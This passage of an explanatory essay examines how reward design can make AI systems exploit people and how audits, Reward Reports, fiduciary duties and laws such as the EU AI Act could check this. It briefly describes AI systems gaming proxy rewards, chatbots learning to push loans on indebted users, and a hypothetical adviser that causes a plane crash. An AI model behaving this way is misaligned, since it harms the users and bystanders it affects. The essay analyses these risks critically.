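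If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but women receive 60% of the showings, the variance is 10%. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, 81% must have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10%. Meta meets the target by adjusting the bids that decide which ad a user sees. The title of *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) indicates that this approach is based on reinforcement learning. The fairness measure has itself become a reward, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other proxy.

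*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies several loopholes in the target. The target counts showings instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, however often the ad is shown. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so a company could leave most showings uncorrected and still comply. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this.

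They then bought 36 matched pairs of ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to turn on the correction. In all 18 relevant pairs, variance by race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The method may explain part of this result, because they had to estimate the eligible shares from the corrected ads themselves. The corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. Both groups saw less of a hair-product ad in four of six comparisons, a case of levelling down. Splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so fairness did not require the loss.

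Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, where no legal target applied. Without any correction, Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product ad's showings. Labeling it as a housing ad reduced their share to 43–44%, but labeling it as a job or credit ad left the share at 55–60%, beyond the limit for housing. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target made a difference.

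The official reviewer could not have discovered most of this, because it recalculates the variance from totals that Meta provides and has no information on costs. Meta also proposes the reviewer, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser.

Outside auditors could test a chatbot in a similar way, by sending the same question with and without signs that the user is in debt or easily led. But an audit that relied on existing fairness methods could miss harm that builds up over months of conversation, or harm to a customer's family. According to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), researchers developed most fairness methods for one-off predictions, and most of those methods represent only the people the system makes decisions about.

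### Publishing what a system is rewarded for

An audit by group shows who loses, but it can't show what the company meant to reward or what it knew. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that administrators publish a document on each system and keep it up to date. It would list the measures in the reward, where they came from and why the company chose them. It would also list measures that the company monitors but doesn't reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why. Other entries would cover known cases of reward hacking, the people whose interests the design leaves out, and how users can contest a decision.

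The changelog, which records each revision and what prompted it, is the most useful part of the report for detecting deliberate unfairness. If the support company's report showed that customers with interpreters were losing refunds, and the next three revisions did not change the reward, a court would have good evidence that the company knew about the harm and accepted it. In Meta's case, that kind of evidence emerged from internal documents during a lawsuit. A report can also name events that require a review, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or a request from a user group with the power to demand an audit.

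Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers on an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The report included questions that a description of the model alone would not, such as how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public release.

The weakness is that the company writes the report. A careless administrator might discover a problem while filling it in, but a dishonest one could describe a reward for avoiding refunds as a reward for "efficient resolution". In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommend making the reports part of external oversight in safety-critical areas, so that third parties can audit them and people can challenge the choices in court. Comparing a report with an outside audit would be harder to evade than either check alone.

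### A duty to act for the user

A duty of loyalty would restrict the company's goal itself, which the checks so far take as given. Trustees and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, so they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. If a lender's chatbot owed its customers that duty, it would be in breach if it endorsed a loan because doing so earned a thumbs-up or a fee. A single indebted customer could complain without having to show that the chatbot treated one group worse than another.

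*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes using the fiduciary standard to instruct AI systems, because nobody can write down the right action for every situation. In Nay's example, an AI adviser rewarded for maximising a client's expected wealth at retirement takes enormous risks. Its designers then reward a high probability of reaching a comfortable sum, and a more capable version makes the client rich in assets that she can't sell without destroying their value. Both rewards failed even though they were reasonable proxies. A fiduciary standard would instead direct the adviser to serve the purpose behind the instruction, and courts have spent a long time working out what that involves.

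If the administrator is unwilling, the standard has to come from the law, because a company that profits from its customers' mistakes won't choose to write loyalty to them into its instructions. Loyalty to users also does nothing for other people and could harm them. Nay, for example, imagines an adviser that bets against shares that would fall after a plane crash, then causes the crash.

Firms that train models on rewards their customers provide can act as a further check. They can test whether a reward favours harmful answers and, if it does, stop the model from learning from it, as *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

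### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act contains a prohibition that comes close to the problem of unfair rewards. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that meet all of the following tests:

- The system exploits a vulnerability of a person or group that is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
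- The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to harm anyone. The ban can cover a company that carelessly rewarded thumbs-ups as well as one that set out to exploit people in debt.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, give examples close to those discussed here. One is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods who are in desperate financial trouble. Another is a game that studies how individual children behave and gives them unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. By that reasoning, a chatbot that learned to push loans on heavily indebted customers would probably fall under the ban.

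Other cases are less clear. Article 5(1)(b) might not cover a companion chatbot that learned to keep lonely adults using it, because the guidelines exclude states such as loneliness that anyone might experience. A neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques may still apply. For Pedro, the simulated methamphetamine user, it could depend on whether his addiction counts as a disability. The lost refunds would usually be too small to count as significant harm, even if the support company discouraged thousands of older customers from claiming them.

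A regulator would also have to link the harm to the vulnerability, which fairness research can help with. The paired notes about Pedro are a good template. If a chatbot recommends a loan when the notes mention debt and advises caution when they don't, the difference is direct evidence of exploitation.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the Act. Since 2 August 2025, it has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The maximum fine is large enough to outweigh the profit from many unfair rewards, if the company thinks a regulator is likely to find out.

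### Two American laws

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

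These rules govern what a chatbot does in particular situations, but not the reward used to train it. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that provision. An operator can therefore still train a companion to maximise the time users spend with it, as long as it provides the warnings and the crisis procedure. The European ban does more to restrict a system's purpose, but it applies only when significant harm is likely, whereas a Californian can sue over a missing safeguard without proving that the chatbot exploited a particular vulnerability.

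Under New York's 2025 law on algorithmic pricing, a business that uses personal data to set an individual customer's price by algorithm must generally say so alongside the price. The law doesn't stop the algorithm from learning that people who urgently need something will pay more. A shopper who sees the notice can look for a better price elsewhere, but someone who is housebound, or who needs the item that day, may have to pay anyway.
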